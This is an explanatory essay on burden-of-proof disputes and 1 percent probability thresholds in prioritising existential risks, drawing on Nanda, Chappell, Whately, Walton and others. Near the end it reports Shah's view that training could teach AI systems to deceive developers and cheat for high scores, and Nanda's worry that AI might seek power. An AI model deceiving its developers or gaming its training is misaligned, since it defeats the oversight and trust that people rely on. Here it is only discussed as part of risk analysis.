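# Burden-of-proof tennis and the 1 percent threshold in existential risk prioritisation

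## Existential risk and the choice between causes

An existential risk (x-risk for short) is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A small number of foundations and research groups try to reduce such risks, but they don't have enough money to address every candidate. Cause prioritisation means deciding which problems should get limited money, time and research. Much of the argument within it is about how likely a catastrophe has to be before anyone should work on it, and who has to show that it is that likely.

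A funder with $10 million for research might have to choose between a proposal on asteroids and one on engineered pathogens. Astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95 percent of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, and the chance that one of that size hits Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. There are no comparable observations for engineered pathogens. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the evidence, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) cites a pair of researchers who call the chance of extinction from such a pathogen "extremely low" but do not rule it out, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts it as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. The funder cannot simply average those two estimates. To choose between the proposals, the funder needs a probability for each risk and a rule for turning those probabilities into a decision.

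The definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, includes both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives cases that would be about as bad as extinction even though people survive, such as a nuclear war whose survivors never get beyond subsistence farming, or a world dictatorship that never ends. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster-risk office, use "global catastrophic risk" for a less severe category, events that could kill at least a tenth of humanity, far more than Covid-19 did, but from which civilisation could recover.

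The probability of an existential catastrophe depends on how severe an event must be to count as one. In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute points out that estimating this probability for nuclear war requires estimating whether the war would be severe enough, as well as how likely it is to happen. Similarly, the asteroid figure of 1 in 120,000 is the chance of an impact. Humanity might well survive an asteroid one kilometre across, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on the chance of extinction from this source.

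### Credence, prior and expected value

Human extinction has no observed frequency, so "probability" in this field usually means credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. Bostrom uses a stricter standard, the credence an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. His example is a cave that may contain a hungry lion. If you can't tell whether it does, the cave is unsafe for you in the sense that matters for your decision, even if it later turns out to be empty.

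A prior is the credence a person holds before weighing the evidence under discussion. In most of science the prior hardly matters, because enough data will lead people with almost any prior to the same conclusion. Existential risk offers very little data, so priors matter far more than usual, as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) explain in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. Suppose one person starts at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 10,000, and both learn of evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The first moves to about 18 percent and the second to about 1 in 5,000. Neither has made a mistake, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about 900.

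To get from credences to a choice, the usual tool is expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed. Many people would rather go by feel. But feel is a poor guide to size, as a study described in 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* found: people offered about the same amount to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000. (80,000 Hours is an organisation that gives careers advice to people who want to do good.)

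So here is the funder's sum, with invented figures for what the grants achieve. Say that $10 million removes a tenth of the asteroid risk but only one ten-thousandth of the pathogen risk, and that either catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of lives saved is then:

- asteroids, at 1 in 120,000: 8 billion × 1/120,000 × 1/10 ≈ 6,700
- pathogens, at 1 in 30: 8 billion × 1/30 × 1/10,000 ≈ 27,000
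- pathogens, at 1 in 1,000: 8 billion × 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 800

For comparison, Alexander Berger, head of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that well-studied health programmes can save a life for around $5,000. At that price, $10 million saves about 2,000 people. Whether the pathogen grant is the best or the worst of the three options therefore depends on a number that nobody can measure.

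Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could still be home to 10<sup>16</sup> human lives. To include future people, the funder could replace 8 billion with this figure, which would raise the expected value of both research grants more than a millionfold. The health programmes would then fall far behind if the funder counted only the people they save directly. The ranking of asteroids and pathogens wouldn't change, so enormous stakes may be a reason to work on existential risks in general, but not to choose one over another.

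Funders do not always act on the results of such calculations. Berger reports that Coefficient Giving compares grants in shared units within a portfolio area, but divides money between very different aims, such as present lives, animal suffering and the survival of humanity, according to how much weight it gives the outlook behind each. He explains that almost any single exchange rate between these aims would send the whole budget to one of them.

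### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The invented figures in the sum (a tenth, one ten-thousandth) did a lot of quiet work. Funders and advisers usually approach that part of the problem through three questions. How much good would it do to solve the problem? That is its importance, or scale. How much of the problem does a given amount of extra effort remove? That is tractability. And how little is everyone else already spending on it? That is neglectedness. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the definitions fit together so that the three multiply. Roughly:

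good done per extra dollar ≈ importance × tractability ÷ current spending

Here tractability means the share of the problem that would go away if spending doubled. The formula divides by current spending because an extra dollar is a larger proportional increase in a small field. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10 percent if the world spends $10 million a year, and by 0.01 percent if it spends $10 billion. People also tend to take the best opportunities first, so later money usually goes to worse ones.

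A huge problem can therefore be a poor use of the next dollar. Ageing plays some part in almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and very few institutes work on its causes, so it does very well on two of the three criteria. But many scientists think it is extremely hard to do anything about, so the product of the three can still be small. Childhood immunisation works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already pay for it. Berger's example of a gap is Strep A, a bacterial disease that kills nearly as many people as HIV/AIDS but gets about a hundredth of the money for vaccine research.

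The probability of an existential catastrophe is part of the risk's importance, since preventing a likely disaster does more good than preventing an unlikely one. 80,000 Hours' scoring table lists ending the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics alongside a 10 percent cut in the risk of extinction, and identifying every dangerous asteroid alongside a cut of 0.00001 percent. Asteroid searches may still be worth funding, because astronomers know how to do them. Establishing that a risk is 1 percent likely settles part of its importance, which is one of three factors.

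The framework is less precise in practice than the multiplication suggests. If nobody has worked on a problem, it may for that reason still be serious and have easy opportunities left, and a careless assessor will then count the same neglect three times. Estimates of tractability are also often guesses. Berger says Coefficient Giving has come to give tractability less weight than the other two factors, after seeing progress on problems its staff had expected to be intractable.

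### Probabilities without a track record

Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires, but there are no past existential catastrophes to count. That would be true whether such catastrophes were nearly impossible or merely hadn't happened yet. Even lesser disasters can be missing from a short record. One with a 0.4 percent chance of happening each year has about a two in three chance of not happening at all in a century.

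Humanity's record of survival is also hard to interpret, because observers on a safe planet or a dangerous one would all look back on an unbroken run of survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that many reassuring estimates ignored this. They corrected for it using the ages of planets and the comparatively late formation of Earth, and concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that planet-destroying natural events happen less than once in a billion years. For natural dangers in general, ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an annual risk of less than 1 in 870,000, estimated from how long the human genus has lasted.

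None of this applies to technology because, as Bostrom observes, people have no track record of surviving dangers they are only now creating. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal similarly points out that a trend line through the deaths artificial intelligence has caused so far would describe existing systems, while the worry is about future ones.

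Researchers use several kinds of evidence instead. They extrapolate from smaller events, for instance by fitting a curve to the death tolls of past biological attacks and estimating how often a far larger one should occur. For an accident with several stages, they multiply the probabilities of the stages, such as the chance of a laboratory infection and the chance that it then spreads outside. They use fault trees to trace a catastrophe back to the failures that could cause it, alone or together. Some scientists adapt existing models, of the climate or of influenza, to extreme cases. Philosophers have offered abstract arguments, such as the doomsday argument, which uses our place in the sequence of all humans to estimate how many are likely to come after us. Individual experts give their own judgement, and surveys pool many such judgements. In one survey of 2,778 published AI researchers,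 between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something equally bad. In structured methods such as the Delphi technique, experts answer in rounds and revise their answers after seeing the group's replies.

Beard and colleagues found no method for estimating existential risk that was best on every count. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from influenza experiments, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Of the sources in the review, 45 percent, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Ord says only that his figures are of the right order of magnitude.

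Bostrom replies to this sort of complaint that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible, though it may also be negligible. Much of the debate is therefore about who bears the burden of proof, meaning the duty to supply reasons, because the difficulty of measurement favours neither side. Baum would add that a number is worth having only if it affects a decision, since an action that lowers a risk at no cost is a good idea whatever the size of the risk. A funder with a single budget rarely has such an option, because money spent on one grant cannot go to another.

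### Action thresholds and drop thresholds

People often use probability cut-offs instead of computing an expected value for everything. An action threshold is the probability above which they consider a risk worth acting on, and a drop threshold is the probability below which they abandon a cause or research area. The two thresholds can differ, and in medicine they usually do.

Doctors have had a formal version of this since 1980. Below a "test threshold" for the probability of disease, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above a "treatment threshold", the doctor treats without more tests, and between the two, the doctor investigates. De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues (2020), in *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, gave general practitioners in Switzerland and the United States short descriptions of patients whose true chance of disease was known from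 clinical scores. For a streptococcal sore throat, the doctors started testing at a probability of about 16 percent and started treating at about 88 percent. For appendicitis, the figures were 52 and 69 percent. The thresholds depend on what is at stake on each side. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example that a doctor may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

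Funders also have a middle band between dropping a risk and committing to it. Coefficient Giving's *Cause Selection* describes starting on a new area with a "shallow investigation", in which staff talk to a few experts and do some background reading. Only promising areas go on to a longer study, and then perhaps to specialist staff and a commitment of several years. A risk can be far too uncertain for that commitment and still deserve a shallow investigation. Whether to drop it altogether is a separate decision. The probability low enough to justify dropping it depends on what the research costs and what it might achieve, and a funder can look for the point at which the two break even.

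The claim that "a 1 percent chance is enough to act on" sets an action threshold but leaves open whether half a percent is also enough. Treating this sufficient condition as a necessary one can lead a funder to reject valuable grants, as the asteroid proposal shows. Its probability was 1 in 120,000, less than a thousandth of one percent. On the figures invented earlier, the grant still saved 6,700 lives in expectation, more than three times as many as the health programmes saved for the same money. A funder who dropped everything under 1 percent would have rejected the proposal without calculating its expected benefit.

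## What a burden of proof is and how the argument becomes tennis

When a funder and an applicant disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, one of them will often say that the burden of proof is on the other. That duty to supply reasons comes with a rule: the other side's position stands if nobody supplies any. The trouble is in the word "stands", which can refer to three different rules:

- a debate rule: who has to speak next
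- a belief rule: what to believe if nobody speaks
- an action rule: what to do in the meantime

Suppose a researcher asks a committee for $10 million to study engineered pathogens. She may have to make her case first, because the proposal is hers. That doesn't mean the committee should believe the risk is zero until she does. Whatever its members believe about the risk, the committee could withhold the money until it has heard her, or pay for a small study first.

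This three-way split builds on a distinction in Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster's *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (2012) between a duty to have evidence and a duty to provide it. If you believe that dinosaurs are extinct, you need evidence, but you don't normally have to produce it in conversation, whereas someone who denies that they are extinct can expect to be asked why. You have the first duty for as long as you hold the belief, but the second can pass to the other person once you have met it. Tennis is possible only because the duty to provide evidence can move between people in this way.

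For Aijaz and colleagues, the duty to have evidence covers actions as well as beliefs, but it works differently for each. If all you want is the truth, neither side gets an easier standard, because whatever raises the probability of a claim lowers the probability of its opposite by the same amount. For actions, the standard depends on how bad each mistake would be. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, imagine a handyman whose ladder is too short for the gutters he has come to clean. The householder offers him another. He shouldn't climb it without good evidence that it is safe, since a fall is much worse than a blocked gutter. But he doesn't have to believe that it is unsafe, and can stay on the ground without forming an opinion. When the two possible mistakes are equally bad, as when a driver has to guess between left and right at a fork, neither option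 is the default.

The debate rule has more to do with saving time. Aijaz and colleagues would ask a person who reports cold fusion, or who says the Crimean War was faked, to speak first, because nobody can check every wild claim. A tax office asks taxpayers about their income because taxpayers have the records. For existential risk these two reasons can conflict. Extinction sounds like a wild claim, which suggests that those who warn of it should speak first (the philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Yetter Chappell disagree about this), but the laboratory doing the dangerous work may have the best evidence. The person who speaks first also need not prove the claim. According to Aijaz and colleagues, it may be enough to say that the information came from an expert, and then the doubter has as much explaining to do as the claimant.

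### Presumption

The side without the burden has the "presumption" in its favour. The classic account is by the English clergyman Richard Whately, in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). For Whately, a presumption in favour of a view means that the view stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it, whether or not it is probable. His main example is the prisoner on trial, who is presumed innocent. This means only that the accusers have to make their case and he doesn't. The court doesn't take his innocence for granted, because then it would have to release him at once, and nobody supposes that most prisoners are innocent.

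Whately compares this position to a fortress. Troops who could hold it against any attack may lose if they march out to fight in the open. Similarly, a man who answers a baseless accusation by trying to prove his innocence may find that his evidence is thin, and end up looking guilty. A sceptic about engineered pathogens gives up the same advantage by trying to prove that no disease could ever kill everyone, because it is much easier to defend the claim that the other side hasn't shown that one could.

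Whately gives the presumption to existing institutions, because change is not a good in itself, and to prevailing opinion. He also saw that presumptions can conflict. Someone who wants to abolish a restriction faces the presumption against change, but can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must show that it is needed. In a dispute over abolishing a ban on making influenza viruses more transmissible, each side could claim the presumption without saying anything about influenza.

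A presumption can also change sides. Whately, a clergyman, held that the first Christians had the burden of proof because their religion was new, and that by his own day the burden had passed to those who denied Christianity. If long acceptance can move the burden, then which side bears it is poor evidence of what is true.

Dare and Kingsbury describe what can happen when scientists treat an accepted view as the default belief. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting that a bacterium was linked to stomach ulcers, which doctors blamed on acid. The Australian Gastroenterology Society received 67 submissions for its annual meeting that year and rejected only eight, including Marshall's. In 1988 a controlled trial of antibiotics showed that the bacterium did play a part, but the US National Institutes of Health didn't accept antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. We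 can't infer from one case how often newcomers are right, and most surprising medical claims are probably wrong. But a low prior would have been enough to make doctors cautious about this one, so they didn't need to hold it to a stricter standard of evidence as well.

Whately also warns the side without the burden of proof that people who have never had to defend a belief often don't know the reasons for it, so the first objections they hear can seem stronger than they are. That could easily happen to a funder who has always assumed that humanity will survive.

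### What a judge does

The phrase "burden of proof" comes from the courts. Cargile (1997) explains in *On the Burden of Proof* that it originally referred to something a judge determined. The court accepted some claims as true, and the judge could assign either party the job of proving the rest. In *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation*, Walton and Macagno (2010) separate the burden of persuasion, which stays with one party for the whole trial, from the burden of producing evidence on a particular point, which can shift between the parties.

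The law also sets how much proof is enough. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases the winner's evidence only has to be more convincing than the loser's. American police can search a house on "probable cause", which requires much less evidence than a conviction. A court can therefore allow an investigation on weaker evidence without prejudging the verdict, much as a funder can pay for a shallow investigation of a risk it isn't ready to commit to working on.

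A verdict is an action, and it can differ from what everyone in the courtroom believes. Dare and Kingsbury cite a New Zealand case in which police found cannabis in a man's pocket and the judge dismissed the charge because the search had been illegal. The judge could do this while still believing that the man had the cannabis. Courts sometimes exclude good evidence because, besides finding the truth, they want to protect people's rights and make the police obey the law.

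No judge presides over an argument about existential risk. The closest legal example is one that Walton and Macagno take from the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A property owner wants an investor to put money into his property, and another man opposes it. The investor will pay only if persuaded that the property is profitable, so if he stays in doubt, the opponent wins without having to argue. Wigmore calls this the "risk of nonpersuasion". The opponent also runs a risk by staying silent, because he can't tell how much it will take to persuade the investor, and a weak argument might be enough. Someone asking a foundation for money is in the owner's position.

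In this example the burden comes from the investor's own rule about when to pay, not from a fact about the property. An investor who is more afraid of missing a bargain might pay unless someone talked him out of it.

A general rule taken from the law may not settle who has the burden of proof when there is no judge. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) considers rules that would assign the burden by the form of a claim, by how strongly people believe it, or by the consequences of getting it wrong, and concludes that none of them helps. That conclusion is about philosophical questions, and a funder is better off because it can announce a rule for its own money.

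Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, treats an argument as a dialogue in which two people take turns, each keeps track of what they have committed themselves to, and agreed rules determine what counts as success. If they settle at the start who has to prove what, and how strongly, they can check after a limited number of turns whether that burden has been met. Walton thinks that otherwise an argument on a controversial question could go on forever.

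The two people also need to know what kind of argument they are having. In what Walton calls a dispute, each side has a claim to prove, so both have a burden. In a weaker kind of disagreement, one person makes a claim and the other only doubts it, so only the first has a burden. A sceptic who says "you haven't shown that the risk is 1 percent" is only doubting, but takes on a burden by saying "the risk is below 1 percent". Sceptics may be tempted to argue only for doubt and then act as if they had proved the risk is below 1 percent, particularly if the funder drops risks below that threshold.

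Even a fair way of scoring the debate might not settle what a funder should do. Walton describes a Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, whose audience voted before and after hearing the speakers. The speawho gained votes won, so someone with an unpopular position had a fair chance. An advocate who raised a committee's estimate of a risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would do very well by that standard, but the committee might still be right to turn her down.

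### Burden tennis

The comparison with tennis goes back at least to Daniel Dennett's *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988). In *Psychosemantics*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that beliefs and desires are real states that cause what people do, and that a scientific psychology could vindicate the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by them. Dennett thought Fodor was too wise to believe he could flatly disprove his opponents, so he kept making claims about who had the burden of proof. Dennett called this "burden-tennis" and said that Fodor mostly played it solitaire, against an imaginary Granny or Aunty whose objections he could word to suit his replies. Some people call the practice the "onus game", from *onus probandi*, the Latin for burden of proof.

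Dennett also pointed out that Fodor came close to confusing two of the meanings, by offering a rule for action where he needed a reason for belief. Fodor had suggested that, since people don't know how to give up talking about beliefs and desires, they had better try to hold on to them. Dennett accepted this as a research tactic of trying the boldest theory first and seeing where it leads, but he was still waiting for an argument from "we can't do without it" to "it is true".

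People played burden-of-proof tennis long before it had that name. Dare and Kingsbury quote a dialogue by the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley in which one character will go on believing in matter until someone gives him good reasons not to, and the other replies that whoever affirms a thing should prove it. The game can start over less deep questions too. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, find that people often misapply the burden of proof or use it merely as a rhetorical gambit.

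Here is an invented match about engineered pathogens. Maya has applied for the $10 million, and Tom sits on the committee.

1. Maya says there is at least a 1 percent chance that an engineered pathogen will wipe out humanity this century, and that the committee should pay for her research unless someone shows the chance is lower. This is an action rule, under which the money goes out by default.
2. Tom answers that she made the claim, so she has to support it. This is the debate rule, and a fair use of it. He hasn't said anything about her default, though.
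3. Maya says that nobody has good data, Tom included, and that nobody has shown such a pathogen to be impossible, so her 1 percent stands. She has slid from the debate rule to the belief rule. Tom's failure to refute her figure doesn't make it correct. "Not impossible" would fit one in a billion just as well.
4. Tom says that in that case she has no evidence, and the chance is practically zero. He has made the same slide in the other direction, by treating her poor performance in the debate as information about pathogens.
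5. Maya points out that if Tom is wrong, 8 billion people die, and if she is wrong, the funder has lost $10 million. So he should have to prove that the risk is negligible. The cost of each mistake is relevant to the action rule, though people disagree about how much it should lower the standard of proof. But Maya has slid from there to the debate rule. High stakes might be a good reason to pay for research, and they still don't make Tom the person who knows about pathogens.
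6. Tom says that the committee never pays until someone has made the case. Nobody has, so it can treat the risk as below 1 percent and close the file. He begins with an action rule (no money for now), slides to the belief rule (the risk is small), and uses that belief to justify a much bigger action, which is dropping the subject for good.

After six turns, neither of them has said anything about how an engineered disease might spread, how often laboratories have accidents, or whether people in remote places would survive. Maya could easily have answered Tom's first question with whatever evidence she had, however weak, and Tom could have told her how much evidence would be enough. They might then have agreed that she should go first, that neither of them knew the probability, and that the committee would pay for a two-month review before deciding about the $10 million.

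### The argument from ignorance

Maya's second turn and Tom's reply to it are both arguments from ignorance. This is usually described as taking a claim to be true because nobody has proved it false, or false because nobody has proved it true. Walton describes the error as a shift from not accepting a claim to accepting its opposite. Its shortest form is the pair of questions "Why A?" and "Why not A?"

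It is sometimes reasonable to answer a question with a question. If Maya asks why the committee is ignoring the most likely cause of human extinction, Tom can fairly ask why she thinks it is the most likely. Her question contains a claim, and if he simply answers, he will seem to have accepted it.

Walton also thinks some arguments from ignorance are reasonable. His example is a thorough FBI investigation that finds no evidence that a man called Bob is a Soviet spy. The investigators can tentatively conclude that he isn't, because they would probably have found something if he were. Such an argument is stronger when the search has been more thorough.

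Suppose Tom's committee gives a credence of 1 percent to the claim that someone could build a particular kind of pathogen. It orders a review that would find warning signs 80 percent of the time if the claim is true, and 10 percent of the time, by false alarm, if it isn't. The review finds nothing. The chance of that was 20 percent if the claim is true and 90 percent if it is false, so the new credence is:

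(0.01 × 0.2) ÷ (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.002

That is about 0.2 percent, down from 1 percent. If nobody did a review, the committee was certain to have no findings whether or not the claim is true, so its credence should stay at 1 percent. Tom's "no evidence, so practically zero" treats the lack of a review as if it were a review that found nothing. Maya's version has the same fault, because nobody has seriously tried and failed to prove such a pathogen impossible.

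Ignorance can also be a good enough reason to act. Walton imagines a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should handle it as if it were, and then check. But if he told people that the gun *was* loaded, he would be making a claim he had no evidence for.

Sometimes an agreed rule makes the argument legitimate. In another of Walton's cases, a woman says that a dry cleaner lost her dress, but she has no receipt and the shop has no record of it. The judge finds for the shop because the customer has to prove that she handed the dress over. She couldn't have won by arguing that the shop was unable to prove she hadn't. A funder can similarly make a rule of refusing any application without evidence. It would then be deciding where its money goes without having learned anything about the risk.

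An advocate's failure to show that a risk reaches 1 percent does not show that the risk is smaller. A funder who acts only on risks shown to be above 1 percent can still turn the advocate down for now, but a funder who wants to drop the area because its risk is below 1 percent needs some reason to think that it is.

### Stating priors instead

Some people would like to drop talk of burdens and have each person say "my prior is this, and here is why" instead of "the burden of proof is on you". The idea has come up in arguments about whether to pause AI development, where each camp tends to say that the other has the burden. A prior for AI depends on where you start. You might start from new technologies in general, most of which nobody paused, or from a comet on course for Earth, or from a survey of experts. Someone who just assigns the burden has usually chosen one of these starting points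 already, without saying so.

This is a real improvement for the belief rule. Tom could no longer go from "no evidence" to "practically zero", because a person with no new evidence stays at their prior, and he would have to say what his was. He might say 1 in 10,000, since no disease has ever killed off humanity. Maya might say 1 in 100, because someone who designs a disease can combine traits that rarely occur together in nature. They could then argue about how much the history of natural disease tells us about engineered disease, which is a question that people who know about pathogens can help with.

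The debate rule is different, because Tom can say that his prior is low and Maya can say that hers is high without obliging anyone to find out more. If a proper review would take a specialist six months, their priors don't determine who should do it or who should pay. Tom and Maya can also play tennis with the priors themselves, each insisting that the other's comparison is the one that needs defending.

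Priors don't set the default action either. Even if Maya and Tom both settled on 1 percent, they could disagree about whether the committee should pay, wait or order a review. The committee keeps its money while they talk, so for Maya a year of discussion has the same result as a refusal. If they were discussing whether to stop an experiment already under way, the delay would favour the people running it. Whoever benefits from the default has little reason to hurry. A committee can reduce that advantage by setting a date for its decision and saying beforehand what it will do if the two sides still disagree.

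## The argument that a 1 percent chance is enough to act on

Some people who worry about existential risk try to get out of burden-of-proof tennis by claiming only that a catastrophe has at least a 1 percent chance of happening. This is much easier to defend than the claim that a catastrophe is likely, and they argue that 1 percent is enough to act on when everyone's life is at stake. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 80 million deaths in expectation.

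### Nanda's two figures

Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, of his blog, subtitled *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, made this argument to other effective altruists. (Neel Nanda is an AI safety researcher, and effective altruism, or EA, is a movement of people who look for the most effective ways to do good.) The movement's introductory courses spent a lot of time on moral philosophy, including longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Nanda thought newcomers could do without most of it. He isn't a longtermist himself, and he gives people alive today much more weight than people in the distant future. Two claims of fact seemed to him enough for most of the movement's practical conclusions:

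- AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime.
- Biological risks have at least a 0.1 percent chance of doing so.

He says an advocate has to justify at least one of these figures before asking anybody to spend a career on AI or biology. Both are meant as lower bounds, not best guesses. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20 percent, so he expected to be able to defend 1 percent. He called 0.1 percent a reasonable lower bound for biology, and added that it wasn't his field.

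Nanda's case for the AI figure starts from the human brain. Evolution is a very inefficient process, and the brain it produced had to run on little energy and fit through the birth canal. Engineers don't have those constraints, so they may be able to build something more intelligent. Gorillas survive mainly because people let them, and humanity could end up in the same position relative to AI. It is also notoriously hard to specify exactly what an AI system should do, and a system that could plan and understood how power works might seek power as a means to whatever goal it had. As for timing, AI research was less than 70 years old, and Nanda reckoned that one approach lasts 10 to 30 years, so even if the current approach failed, there would be time for another in his lifetime.

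You can't calculate 1 percent from any of this. Nanda found the story plausible enough to put the chance at 1 percent or more. He also told newcomers they were right to be sceptical at first.

On biological risk, he starts from Covid-19, which by his figure had killed 15 million people. He asks the reader to imagine the same disease with the death rate of smallpox, about 30 percent. Laboratories have tried to make bird flu spread between people, and some companies that make DNA to order might not stop a customer who wanted smallpox. But he admits that extinction is a very high bar, because the disease would also have to kill Australian farmers and the crews of nuclear submarines. He thinks a disease that killed 99 percent of people might lead to extinction, and that the collapse of civilisation would be worth preventing even if humanity survived. So part of his case for working on biological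 risk doesn't depend on the 0.1 percent figure.

A 0.1 percent chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths, about half of that Covid toll. Nanda also points out that we expect planes and bridges to be far safer than 0.1 percent, and you can agree with that without wanting to maximise expected value in everything. One of his readers suggested that if your doctor told you that you had a 1 percent chance of dying in the next wave of Covid, you would probably go to a lot of trouble to avoid it. That seems right to me for most people, but it helps that they would know what to do: stay at home, wear a mask, and wait for a better vaccine.

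### Chappell's argument, premise by premise

Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, was writing for philosophers who didn't think AI safety was worth discussing. He often couldn't tell whether they believed that the risk was negligible or that we should ignore it even if it wasn't. So he set out an argument and asked them which premise they rejected. In outline:

1. Humanity will develop artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) sooner or later, because nothing in principle prevents it. We can't be confident that it is more than a decade away, and should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it arrives within five years.
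2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, people could gradually lose control of their future.
4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. If there is even a 1 percent chance that within a decade we will develop a technology we can't be confident of surviving, that is a credible near-term risk.

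He concludes that AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions, and leaves open which precautions.

The 1 percent appears in premise 1 as an estimate and in premise 4 as an action threshold. Both times it is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance that everyone dies. Suppose superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of arriving within a decade and, if it arrives, a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The risk of extinction is then 0.1 percent. Chappell doesn't estimate how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone if it arrives, and "can't be confident" is consistent with either 10 or 50 percent. Someone could therefore accept that a 1 percent risk of extinction is enough to act on and still reject premise 4, because the risk it describes may be much smaller.

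The argument relies on a position that Chappell calls x-risk agnosticism. There are several ways to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe this century. You could start from the fact that humanity has never wiped itself out, infer from the lack of any sign of other civilisations that something tends to destroy them, defer to the experts on each risk, or judge the arguments for yourself. Chappell doesn't know which method is best, so he spreads his credence over all of them, and the more pessimistic ones raise the overall estimate. Putting a tenth of your credence in a method that gives 10 percent is enough to get you to 1 percent.

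He thinks anything from about 0.1 to 5 percent is reasonable, and leans towards 1 percent. He says these numbers are basically made up and that he couldn't defend them robustly, and he allows that someone who had studied the risks more closely might reasonably go higher or lower.

Chappell compares existential risks to a nuclear power station. If he lived near one, he would trust that its chance of a catastrophic failure in his lifetime was below 1 in 1,000, but he would still want it to have safety engineers. An existential catastrophe would be much worse, so he thinks society should spend something on investigating and reducing these risks unless it can put the chance below perhaps one in a million, which is 10,000 times lower than 1 percent. He rejects spending nearly everything as fanatical, but thinks 0.001 percent of the world's resources would be too little. That is about $1 billion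 a year in a world economy of roughly $100 trillion.

The comparison with reactor safety is a good answer to anyone who thinks an unlikely disaster never deserves attention. It is less useful for deciding what to pay for, because engineers know a lot about how reactors fail and what their safety systems cost, and an agnostic about existential risk doesn't have that kind of knowledge.

By this point "a 1 percent risk" has meant several things:

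| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | extinction caused by AI | his lifetime | at least 1 percent |
| Nanda | extinction caused by biological risks | his lifetime | at least 0.1 percent |
| Chappell, basic argument | arrival of superintelligence | five years | at least 1 percent |
| Chappell, x-risk agnosticism | existential catastrophe of any kind | this century | about 1 percent |

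Chappell's figure and Nanda's claim fit together less neatly than they seem to. If the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind this century is 1 percent, the chance from AI alone can't be higher. An agnostic who holds exactly Chappell's figure could accept Nanda's claim about AI only by attributing practically all of the risk to AI. But Chappell wants society to act anyway, so he can't think AI has to reach 1 percent by itself.

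### Shah and plausibility without a number

Rohin Shah leads the work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, and alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in 2026, Shah, speaking for himself, said he had seen many arguments that catastrophe could happen but no compelling argument that it would happen by default. He thinks catastrophe is plausible and that this is enough to justify "a significant amount of effort" to prevent it, which is why he does the job.

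Shah discusses the argument that developers might accidentally train AI systems to deceive them, and he agrees that this could easily happen. But the training tasks last perhaps a week or a month at most, so he would expect a deceptive system to learn to cheat for a high score within that time. To want to take over the world, it would need much longer-term goals. He knows of no argument that rules out deception carrying over from short tasks to longer ones, but he doesn't think it is the natural prediction.

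Wiblin, who interviewed Shah, says most people in Shah's field expect AI systems to acquire goals disastrously unlike our own unless developers work extremely hard to prevent it. Shah thinks this is unlikely but does the same kind of work. This gives some support to Nanda's idea that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability, provided they all think it is high enough.

That discussion won't do much to persuade a sceptic, though, because Shah gives reasons but no figure. "Plausible" could mean 20 percent or 0.5 percent, and someone who doubts that the chance is worth acting on would want to know which.

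### A number that nobody estimated

Some people stop listening when they hear "but if there's even a 1 percent chance". Readers of Nanda's post complained that estimates of this kind are often wrong by a factor of more than 100, and that without other evidence they had no reason to believe 1 percent rather than 0.001 percent. The word "even" adds to the problem because it presents 1 percent as a concession to the doubter, who may never have agreed that the chance was that high.

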